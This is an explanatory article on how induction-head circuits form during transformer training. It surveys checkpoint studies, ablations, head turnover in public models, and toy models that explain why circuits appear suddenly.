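# How circuits form in neural networks during training, and which data produces them

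## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to ask where it came from?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, and nobody writes down the steps by which the finished network turns an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to recover those steps. It usually explains them in terms of circuits, which are sets of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole computation as a graph, with components as nodes and flows of information as edges, and defines a circuit as a part of that graph (a subgraph) whose nodes and edges jointly contribute to a particular behaviour.

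Most work on circuits studies models that have finished training. A smaller body of work, developmental interpretability, studies how circuits form during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the first to anatomy and the second to embryology. The best-studied case for both is the induction head, a component of language models that continues repeated text.

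### How a language model computes and learns

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and it is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 4.6 nats when p is 0.01.

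Training is a very long series of small corrections. The training program runs the model on a batch of text, averages the loss, and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. This rule, gradient descent, has no term for algorithms or repeated text, so any structure in the finished weights developed through a series of these steps from a random start. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the series.

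Nearly all work on circuits in language models is about transformers. At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it, so the final stream is the sum of the original encoding and every layer's output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and later components can read what earlier ones wrote. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128, so many heads can use the same stream without interfering with one another.

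Layers contain two sorts of component. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the stream at each position separately. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. A head computes a query vector q from the stream at the current position t, and a key vector k and a value vector v from the stream at each position s up to and including t. The attention it gives to position s is

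A(t, s) ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the weights for each t add up to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of the values, passed through an output matrix, to the stream at t. Elhage and colleagues point out that this splits into two separable jobs. Queries and keys settle where the information comes from. Values and the output matrix settle what moves and how it changes the prediction.

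### The induction circuit, step by step

In the text "violet kettle sings violet kettle", we can treat each word as one token. Anyone who notices the repetition expects "sings" next, although hardly any text contains the phrase "violet kettle sings".

A transformer with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs handles this badly. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a collection of "skip-trigrams", patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A makes C more likely after B. Having seen "keep", the model raises the probability of "mind" after "in". One-layer models often copy tokens this way, but only into places where learned statistics already make the copied token plausible. In a single layer, the key at each position is computed only from that position's token and its place in the text, so it holds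 no information about neighbouring tokens. A head at the second "kettle" could therefore at best find the first "kettle", which is one place before the token it needs to copy.

In a two-layer network, a head in the later layer can use the output of a head in the earlier layer. The induction circuit consists of two such heads, and the table shows the state of the text after the first head and before the second.

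| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the current token, "kettle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violet | (nothing before it) | no |
| 2 | kettle | "violet came before" | no |
| 3 | sings | "kettle came before" | yes |
| 4 | violet | "sings came before" | no |
| 5 (current) | kettle | "violet came before" | no |

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 3 now encodes both its own token, "sings", and the token before it, "kettle".

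The induction head, in the later layer, forms its query at position 5 from the current token, "kettle". Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote its output, so the key at position 3 matches. The head attends there, and its value and output matrices copy the token there, which raises the logit of "sings". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the identity of the attended token has almost no effect on whether the head attends to it. The circuit would work with any other words in place of "kettle" and "sings", so it carries out a general rule (after A B … A, expect B), even on strings of tokens that never occurred together in training.

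Real models don't always match this description. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, of a different route to the same behaviour. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes that copy's *position* to the induction head, which attends to the token after it. It is also rare for a single previous-token head to feed a single induction head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a small two-layer transformer on a synthetic task and found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads, with a lot of redundancy among them. "Induction circuit" therefore names a type of circuit, and a given model may contain several overlapping instances of it.

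### What researchers measure

Because the wiring varies, and because weights are hard to read in models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behaviour. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, memorised word statistics don't help the model predict them.

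The prefix-matching score measures the attention half of the definition. If the repeated block is p tokens long, an induction head at position t should attend to position t − p + 1. In its simplest form, the score is the average attention a head gives to that position, so a score near one means that almost all the attention goes where induction requires. The score does not measure copying. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. On ordinary text, this head helped with translation by attending from a sentence in one language to the matching next word in another. They guessed that later layers complete the translation.

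A separate number, the in-context learning score, describes the whole model. In-context learning means using the preceding text to predict better, with no change to the weights. Some researchers use the phrase for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues use it more broadly, for the fall in loss as a text goes on, and define the score as the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. A more negative score means more benefit from context. Their models with more than one layer ended up with a score of roughly −0.4 nats, which corresponds to giving the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. A flat score can hide continuing change during training, because the score is a difference and prediction at the 50th token keeps improving too.

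Neither number shows that induction heads *cause* the improvement. Researchers test for causation with ablation, or switching off a component and seeing what the model loses. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that ablating induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and describe the evidence there as mainly correlational.

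Ablating components one at a time can miss redundancy between them. In the model that Singh and colleagues trained, switching off the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and switching off any other single head had almost no effect. When they switched off every second-layer head except the strongest, accuracy was still about 98 percent. Either the strongest head alone or the other heads together could do nearly the whole task.

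All of these tests apply to one set of weights at a time. In counterfactual retraining, researchers train again with some data removed, repeated or reweighted, and compare the resulting models. This is the most direct test of what data did, but every comparison requires a training run. Barez and colleagues say that researchers rarely do it at realistic scale for this reason. One exception they describe is the work of O'Brien and colleagues, who trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters on the data, to see whether filtering would keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. A similar method that needs less compute is the forked run, in which researchers start several continuations from one checkpoint and vary a single factor between them.

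### Four questions inside one

People answer the question "Where did this circuit come from?" in at least four ways. Of an induction head, they might say that it formed early in training, that it formed after or together with a previous-token head, that it formed because it lowered the loss, or that it formed because the training text repeats itself. All four answers could be true at once, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

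*When it formed* is the easiest question to answer. For induction heads, one computes every head's prefix-matching score at each checkpoint and finds where it rises. The date is only as precise as the checkpoint spacing, and Olsson and colleagues had about 15 checkpoints for their large models. A date also doesn't establish cause. If induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, the heads may have caused the improvement. Or, as Olsson and colleagues suggest, the model may have first learned to combine layers at that point, which would make possible both induction heads and other, unmeasured mechanisms that could explain the improvement.

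To learn *by what sequence of changes* a circuit formed, researchers need to measure its parts separately. Barez and colleagues describe "progress measures", quantities computed from a model's internals that change continuously while a mechanism forms, sometimes well before the behaviour it produces appears. Researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so it seems they could easily miss a temporary structure that helped early on and then disappeared. The order in which parts form also doesn't show whether one depends on another. Singh and colleagues raise this objection to checkpoint studies in general. To address it, they used software that holds chosen activations fixed while training continues, which let them see what the remaining parts learn when one part is already in place.

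*Why the loss favoured it* is the hardest of the four to state properly. An answer has to explain how small steps reached the circuit, and why they reached it rather than another mechanism that predicts the same text about as well. Showing that a model with the circuit has a lower loss is not enough, because gradient descent responds only to the slope at the current weights and, as Singh and colleagues remark, presumably neither a previous-token head nor an induction head reduces the loss much on its own. Explaining this takes a theory of the loss around the weights, or experiments that make the circuit easier or harder to build. Olsson and colleagues ran one such experiment. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise never gain much in-context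 learning, then acquired it. Ablating a head in a finished model could not have shown what the circuit's formation brought about, because ablation tests only what the head does now.

Asking which data produced a circuit means asking what in the training text favored it. Induction can help or hurt prediction, depending on the text. Olsson and colleagues found that once induction heads had formed, the model got much better at completing "Dursley" in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. It got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Whether the circuit improves prediction overall therefore depends on how often the text repeats itself and how often it breaks the pattern.

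Training data attribution looks for the responsible examples by estimating how much each training example contributed to something the trained model does. OLMoTrace, a tool that Barez and colleagues describe, finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training data. This works for memorised facts, but not for an induction head, which passes its test on random strings that appear nowhere in the data. For an induction head, researchers have to estimate influence from gradients or retrain the model.

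### What open model suites make possible

None of these questions can be answered from the finished model alone. Dating a circuit requires checkpoints saved during training, and tracing it to data requires the training data. Retraining requires the full recipe, and forking a run requires the recipe and a checkpoint to start from. In 2022, getting these materials mostly meant training the models oneself, as Olsson and colleagues did at Anthropic, an AI company. They followed 34 transformers through training, with one run for each.

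Barez and colleagues credit public model suites, such as Pythia and OLMo, with opening up the systematic study of training. Pythia's training text is a public collection called the Pile. Because the checkpoints are public, anyone can repeat a measurement or try a new one on the same training run. The text is public too, so anyone can check a claim about which examples mattered. Researchers can also compare runs with different random seeds to separate what the training setup reliably produces from what happened by chance, which they can't do with a single run.

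If a model's weights are public but its training history is not, a researcher can find its induction heads, score them and ablate them, but cannot learn when they formed or from what data. Barez and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which are considerably harder to fine-tune than comparable models. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the training behind that resistance, so outsiders can measure it but cannot trace its origin. If a model is available only as a service that returns text, researchers cannot even compute the prefix-matching score, because it requires the attention weights. Any claim about how circuits formed in such a model rests on either its developer's word or analogy with open models.

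## When do induction heads form, and do the same heads remain the circuit?

Olsson and colleagues gave the first account of when induction heads form, by following Anthropic models through training. Outsiders could not inspect those models. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared early, within a short period of training that the paper calls a phase change. A researcher has since made a similar measurement on three public models. In two of them, some of the heads that first carried out induction had stopped doing so by the end of training.

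### The phase change

The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through a large model's training. Before the window, the models predicted the 500th token of a text less than 0.15 nats better than the 50th. Afterward the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. This was true of two-layer models and of one with 13 billion parameters. Prefix-matching scores rose abruptly in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change.

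The loss curve also has a visible bump in this window. Training loss normally falls fast at first and then ever more slowly, but here the fall briefly steepened, the only break in that pattern. Because the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, it usually doesn't show when a model learns a single skill, such as arithmetic, the example Olsson and colleagues give. A visible bump therefore suggests that predictions changed across a large share of ordinary text.

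To see how the predictions changed, they recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 tokens, each taken from a different text. They then plotted the checkpoints on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The path of each multi-layer model turned sharply during the window, but the one-layer model's path did not.

They also looked for more mundane explanations. Small models trained only on books went through the same change. A scheduled cut in the small models' weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, came at about 5 billion tokens, after the change was over. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is harder to rule out. In the small models, it was still rising to its full value until 1.5 billion tokens, and the change came at about 1 to 3 billion, somewhat earlier than the main reported window.

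### How much of the 2022 evidence is causal

None of these measurements shows that the heads caused the improvement, since both could follow from the model learning to combine its layers. The "smeared key" experiment, in which Olsson and colleagues let each head blend in the previous token's key, bears on this. The key at position j becomes a mixture:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Training sets α separately for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1, so a head can use the previous key or ignore it. In the kettle example, the key at "sings" can now contain "kettle", so one head can perform induction by itself.

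Smeared keys give every attention head information about the preceding token. If induction heads drive in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it sooner. If the heads are only one cause among several, part of the improvement should come earlier and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the change, and two-layer models with them went through it earlier than controls trained in the same way. The one-layer result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the change depends on combining attention layers. However, smearing could also help mechanisms other than induction, because it affects every head.

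This was one of six arguments in the paper, which differ a good deal in kind.

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | All sizes |
| Smeared keys shift both together | Interventional | Small models, weakly to large ones |
| Ablating induction heads removes in-context learning | Causal | Small models only |
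| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | Large models |
| The heads' known mechanism should help with later tokens | Mechanistic | Mainly small models |
| Small and large models look alike on these measures | Analogy | Large models |

The ablations are the strongest of the six lines of evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues ran them at checkpoints throughout training. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Later experiments test the link by altering the training data.

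In their six-layer attention-only model, one head that developed in the second half of training failed the induction test, yet ablating it changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the phase change would. They listed this as an unexplained curiosity. It was an early sign that a test for induction behaviour can miss heads whose removal has similar effects.

### Dating the heads in public models

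In the single-author preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked the heads of three public models that each use about one billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, OLMo 1B on about 3 trillion tokens, and OLMoE on 5.1 trillion. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters in total because it is a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer contains many alternative blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. Xu reports using ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the paper lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

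The screening test resembles the prefix-matching score. Xu built 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again later. For each head, Xu measured the attention from the second A to B and divided it by a baseline for the other positions. Xu calls this ratio selectivity and counts a head as part of the induction circuit when its selectivity reaches 50. If the baseline is the average attention to each other position, a selectivity of 50 means that about a sixth of the head's attention goes to B. Xu computed similar ratios for heads that attend to the previous token, the first token, the earlier copy of the current token, and a few other targets. Like the prefix-matching score, these ratios don't measure whether the head copies what it attends to.

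At least three heads passed the induction test at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint in Pythia, at 20 billion tokens in OLMoE and at 23 billion in OLMo. The heads may have formed earlier. OLMoE has no public checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed at any time before that. In Pythia, the head that ended up most selective scored 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, with no measurements in between.

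In the same paper, Xu also scored Pythia at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, to estimate the noise in the test. The most selective head already scored 125, so the first induction head in this training run seems to have formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. That is within the range of 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported for their small models.

Xu also looked for an earlier sign that a head was about to specialise, by measuring how varied its output was. Xu collected the head's outputs on all 2,000 sequences into a matrix with singular values σ_i, which give the strength of the output along each independent direction, and computed

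PR = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

This participation ratio is 1 for a head that always writes along one direction and 20 for a head that spreads its output evenly over 20 directions. In Pythia's top induction head, it jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head's selectivity was still below 1. All ten final induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models already had a high participation ratio by the time they passed. Researchers can't use the ratio to predict what a head will become, though, because it also rises in heads that specialise in something else.

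Later in training, many heads come to put most of their attention on the first token of a text, regardless of the text's content, a pattern called an attention sink. Xu treats this as a way for a head to do nothing useful on a given input. At the final checkpoint, these heads made up 58 percent of all heads in Pythia, 76 percent in OLMoE and 81 percent in OLMo. None of the three models ever had one in its first two layers, and the earliest ones appeared in the middle layers or above.

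In OLMo, first-token heads became a majority at 264 billion tokens, 11.5 times the token count at which three induction heads had formed. In OLMoE, they became a majority at 419 billion tokens, a ratio of 21. Xu concludes that the two kinds of head arise in two separate transitions. The order is well supported for OLMo, but the size of the gap depends on which milestone is used. In OLMoE, first-token heads passed 10 percent of all heads at 41 billion tokens, only twice the token count of the first public checkpoint. In Pythia, they passed 10 percent at the same checkpoint where the induction heads appeared. Olsson and colleagues made no claim about when first-token heads form, so the result does not contradict them.

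### Heads that leave and heads that join

More surprisingly, Xu found that in each model, the heads that passed the test at the first checkpoint where any did only partly overlapped with the final circuit. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

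Different histories can produce the same index. If five heads pass early, three pass at the end, and two appear on both lists, the index is 2/6, or 0.33, and three early heads have been lost. If only one head passes early, and it still passes at the end along with two new heads, the index is 1/3, also 0.33, but no head has been lost. Pythia and OLMoE both lost strong early heads. OLMo, by Xu's account, only gained heads, so its low overlap is not evidence that induction heads get replaced.

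Two heads in OLMoE illustrate the turnover. At 20 billion tokens, head 1 in layer 6 had a selectivity of 156, the second highest in the model. By the end of training, its selectivity had fallen to 1, which means that B got no more attention than any other position. The head now attended to the earlier copy of the current token instead. In the kettle example, it would attend to the first "kettle" rather than to "sings". Meanwhile, the selectivity of head 8 in layer 9 rose from 25, half the threshold, to 165. This head had already begun to form the induction pattern when the circuit first appeared, and it joined the circuit as that pattern strengthened.

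A head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to the task. Xu tested for this with group ablation, switching off a set of heads together and measuring how often the model's top prediction was still B. Removing several heads at once partly avoids the problem that other heads can compensate when one is removed. For comparison, Xu also removed random sets of heads from the same layers.

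| Model | Heads removed | Change at formation (points) | Change at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Heads that decayed | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia | Final circuit | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | Heads that decayed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | Heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

In Pythia, the three decayed heads had all become first-token heads, and by the end the model did no worse without them, so they had left the circuit. In OLMoE, the effect of removing a decayed head depended on what it had turned into. Removing one that now attended to the first token lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, no more than removing random heads. Removing head 1 in layer 6, which now attended to earlier copies of the current token, lowered it by 3.1 points. Removing a head in layer 3 that had attended to earlier copies throughout, and had never qualified as an induction head, lowered it by 3.2 points,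 compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

Xu argues that finding the earlier copy is itself a step in induction, so head 1 changed roles within the circuit. That step is part of the other route, for which Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, and not of the version built on a previous-token head. Xu did not trace the connections between these heads, so the ablations show that the heads matter for the task but not how. Whatever the mechanism, the selectivity test misses some working parts of the circuit, so an overlap of 0.29 probably overstates how much of OLMoE's working circuit changed.

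These results are tentative. By the end of training, the models answered correctly on this synthetic task only about 4 or 5 percent of the time, so a 3-point loss is most of their accuracy. A single random comparison set could shift the result by several points, which is why Xu used four to eight. The models lost 10 points at formation, so their accuracy must have been above 10 percent then, which makes the early and late columns hard to compare. Each model also comes from one training run, and Xu expects different heads to leave or join in other runs.

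The dates for OLMo also contradict one another. Xu reports that three heads passed by 23 billion tokens and that none later dropped out, but also that the last of the three final heads passed only at the final checkpoint. The case for turnover therefore rests mainly on Pythia and OLMoE, and Pythia gives the clearest example of heads leaving the circuit.

### The same algorithm with different parts

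In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already found something similar in a wider set of circuits. They tracked the circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The heads filling a given role could change during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The abilities and the types of component that produced them also appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes.

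Whether a circuit persists therefore depends on whether one describes it as an algorithm with roles for heads to fill or as a list of specific heads. Pythia's induction algorithm has existed since the first few billion tokens of training, but Xu finds that the complete final list of heads first passed the test at 80 billion. The events that first made induction possible may thus explain little about why a particular head performs it at the end of training, since that head may have had no part in induction when those events occurred.

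Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much a model depends on its circuit, which can also change. One of their tasks was indirect-object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a newer model than the OLMo that Xu studied. Eight came from the main training run of about 4 trillion tokens. The other two came from final phases, each with about 51 billion tokens of curated text and a falling learning rate.

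At each checkpoint, they scored every attention head and MLP block on 500 examples of the task and kept the top-scoring share for each example. The circuit consists of the components that made the cut in at least 95 percent of examples. They then compared the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of the same size and mix:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

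With the top 30 percent kept for each example, necessity for this task stayed between 50 and 70 percent from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main run. It fell to between 9 and 13 percent after the curated-data phases.

The experiment can't show that the curated text rebuilt the mechanism, because the learning rate began to fall when the new text was introduced, and either change could be responsible. Necessity would also drop if the model had spread the computation over more components, or if different examples had come to rely on different components. There is some support for the last possibility. In a stricter version that kept only the top 10 percent, the shared components covered 19 to 26 percent of each example's circuit for most of the main run, and 7 percent afterwards. The model also has only 272 components, so removing even a random set can do a lot of harm, which lowers the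 necessity score too.

In five other models, Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that two automatic methods found in the same finished model for the same task. The two circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, lower than the overlap Xu found between the start and end of training. Xu used one test throughout, so disagreement between methods does not explain the turnover. Still, a low overlap between two lists of components is weak evidence that the computation changed, unless ablations support it.

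### What makes formation look sudden

Whether a change looks abrupt depends partly on the time axis. Xu describes the rise of first-token heads as a sharp transition in OLMo and a gradual ramp in Pythia and OLMoE. For each model, the table shows the interval between Xu's reported percentages in which the share of first-token heads rose most, with the speed of that rise calculated in two ways.

| Model | Interval (billion tokens) | Share of heads | Points per billion tokens | Points per doubling of tokens |
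|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6.3 to 80 | 10.9% to 46.1% | 0.48 | 10 |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 | 3.5% to 42.2% | 0.46 | 16 |
| OLMo | 117 to 264 | 7.4% to 70.3% | 0.43 | 54 |

The three models changed at almost the same average rate per token. OLMo's transition looks sharper only on a logarithmic axis, because it came later, when each doubling of the token count covers far more text. On the available checkpoints, the transition took 147 billion tokens, about half of Pythia's whole training run. Both axes are valid, but explaining why the change happens requires specifying which one matters.

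Checkpoint spacing has a similar effect. Olsson and colleagues saved their full-scale models each time the number of training steps doubled, and their window, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, is one doubling wide. A change spread evenly across that window could therefore produce the same plot as one completed in a hundredth of it.

A threshold can make a slow rise look like a step, because a head at 49 counts as absent and a head at 51 as present. The measured size of the circuit also depends on the threshold. When Xu applied the test to random positions in Pythia, the ratio was below about 2 in 99 percent of cases. Using that noise level as the threshold, Xu counted 20 heads with some induction behaviour at 2.1 billion tokens, 43 at 168 billion and 33 at the end of training. With a threshold of 50, the final circuit has three heads.

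A date for the phase change also means little without the metric used to measure it. Selectivity is a ratio whose denominator shrinks as a head concentrates its attention. If the baseline is again the average over the other positions, a head that goes from 40 to 80 percent of its attention on the right token doubles its prefix-matching score, while its selectivity rises sixfold. Other metrics give different dates. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information from each layer of Pythia-410M and measured how steeply their accuracy rose from layer to layer. Rahbar had predicted that this steepness would jump when induction heads formed, but it jumped at step 256, or about half a billion tokens, which Rahbar places before the heads appeared. This is weak evidence for a separate transition, because it comes from one metric in one model.

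The most detailed record of induction heads forming still comes from the small models of Olsson and colleagues (2022), who saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. The change took place between 1 and 3 billion tokens, which covers about 40 checkpoints and 2,000 training steps. This was fast compared with the full run of 10,000 steps, but it did not happen in a single step.

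## Why does the circuit appear suddenly when training proceeds in small steps?

No single training step does much to build an induction head, so the abruptness must come from how the steps add up. The usual explanation is that the circuit's effect depends on the product of its parts' strengths, so a previous-token head and an induction head achieve little without each other. While both are weak, each receives almost no gradient and improves very slowly. As they grow stronger, each increases the other's gradient, and they improve quickly at the end.

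### The arithmetic of parts that multiply

In the smallest version of this idea, a circuit has two parts with strengths a and b, and it works fully when their product is 1:

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, each strength changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss:

da/dt = b(1 − ab)  and  db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each rate contains the other strength as a factor. If both start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of only 0.01, even though the loss is close to its starting maximum of ½. Because they start equal, they stay equal, and the product u = ab obeys

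du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

The solution is ln(u/(1 − u)) = 2t + constant. The left side is −9.21 at the start, where u = 0.0001, −2.20 at u = 0.1, and +2.20 at u = 0.9. So the product takes (9.21 − 2.20)/2 = 3.5 time units to reach 10 percent, and (2.20 + 2.20)/2 = 2.2 more to reach 90 percent.

With a third part, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and each rate contains two other strengths. For three equal strengths,

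da/dt = a²(1 − a³)

At a = 0.01 this rate is 0.0001. The time needed to go from one value of a to another is the integral of 1/(a²(1 − a³)), or equivalently of 1/a² + a/(1 − a³). The product reaches 10 percent when a = 0.464. Getting there from a = 0.01 takes about 98 units of time, with 1/0.01 − 1/0.464 = 97.8 from the first term and 0.1 from the second. The product reaches 90 percent at a = 0.965, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 2.0 units, with 1.1 from the first term and 0.9 from the second.

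| Number of parts | Growth rate of each part at the start | Wait until 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 98 | 2.0 |

The rise takes about the same time in every row, and only the wait grows. With a step size of 0.01, the three-part circuit would look inactive for about 9,800 steps and then appear over 200, although every step follows the same rule. Starting the strengths at 0.001 instead of 0.01 also lengthens the wait, from 3.5 to 5.8 units with two parts and from 98 to 998 with three.

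If all the strengths are exactly zero, the gradient is zero and training never starts. Singh and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, in a three-part version of this loss that uses vectors instead of single numbers. With three parts, the curvature at the saddle is also zero, so the loss around it is much flatter than with two.

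### Supplying the missing parts

The same toy loss suggests a way to find the parts of a real circuit. If c is fixed at its final value from the start, only a two-part problem remains. If b and c are both fixed, a approaches its target exponentially, with no plateau. Singh and colleagues applied this idea to their two-layer transformer using a method they call clamping, in which they supplied some of the computations throughout training and watched how the model learned the rest.

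Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image from the same class as one of the two. The labels were reassigned at random for every sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy the label after it. The loss first settled near 0.69 nats, the level expected from guessing between the two labels in the sequence. It then dropped almost to zero as induction heads formed.

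They divided the circuit's work into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information to the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the value to the output.

| Supplied throughout training | What happened to the loss |
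|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token attention (1) | A similar phase change |
| The whole first-layer job (1 and 2) | A much sharper phase change, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying (5 and the value part of 3) | A short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 steps |
| First-layer job and copying | A more nearly exponential curve |
| Everything except copying | A smooth exponential curve with no phase change |

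From this, they grouped the five computations into three interacting subcircuits: what the first layer does, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. Earlier explanations had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. Experiments that varied the data supported this grouping. Adding image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Each change alone delayed the phase change in the full model.

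Clamping can change the problem in other ways, though. The clamp that supplied the first-layer job also kept its output separate from the original tokens, which made the second layer's work easier. Forcing every first-layer head, rather than just one, to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, perhaps because other heads in that layer help with copying. The grouping also depends on judging the shape of loss curves. The curve was a smooth exponential when the model had to learn only copying. When it had to learn only matching, the curve was merely closer to an exponential than when it also had to learn the first-layer job.

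Perfecting the matching in each ordinary checkpoint still left a phase change in the loss, which made copying seem to have interacting parts of its own. But in the clamped run, the model learned copying smoothly, which the checkpoints could not reveal. In ordinary training, a part that is easy to learn can therefore appear suddenly because it depends on others that have not yet formed.

### Where the first gradient comes from

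The product picture does not explain how the process begins when every part is weak. Untrained attention gives it a small start because it spreads over all earlier positions and so retrieves a little of every token, including the right one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences for a task where the model sees N item-label pairs and must give the label of a query item.

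Their transformer has two attention layers and no MLPs, and it stores each layer's output in a separate space instead of adding it to a shared stream. They assume that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the gradient over the whole data distribution, and that the data favour no direction. Under those conditions, they prove, training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of the model. In experiments only three directions mattered at the end:

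- α, how strongly a label attends to the item before it
- β, how strongly the query attends to a label whose item matches
- γ, how strongly the model copies the retrieved label to its output

Training these three alone produced nearly the same loss curve, slightly faster.

The three grow one after another, starting with copying (γ). Before attention has learned anything, the second layer returns an average over the whole context, and the right label makes up about 1/N of it. Passing that average to the output lowers the loss a little. Matching (β) grows next. The first layer's untrained attention leaves a faint trace of each item at its own label, and once copying is in place, using that trace helps the model, although the gradient is only of order 1/N². Looking back to the item (α) grows last, and it grows quickly because the other two parts now give it a strong gradient.

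Muşat and colleagues prove that the time until copying emerges grows in proportion to N, and the time until the whole circuit exists grows as N². Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the wait about four times as long. This proof needs further assumptions: only the three parameters can change, all inputs are orthogonal, and the query always refers to the last pair. A similar pattern appeared in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), whose experiments measured the plateau on a related recall task:

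T = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

According to that fit, doubling the number of pairs makes the plateau 4.8 times as long, and doubling the vocabulary makes it 1.7 times as long. The exponent for pairs is a little higher than the predicted 2.

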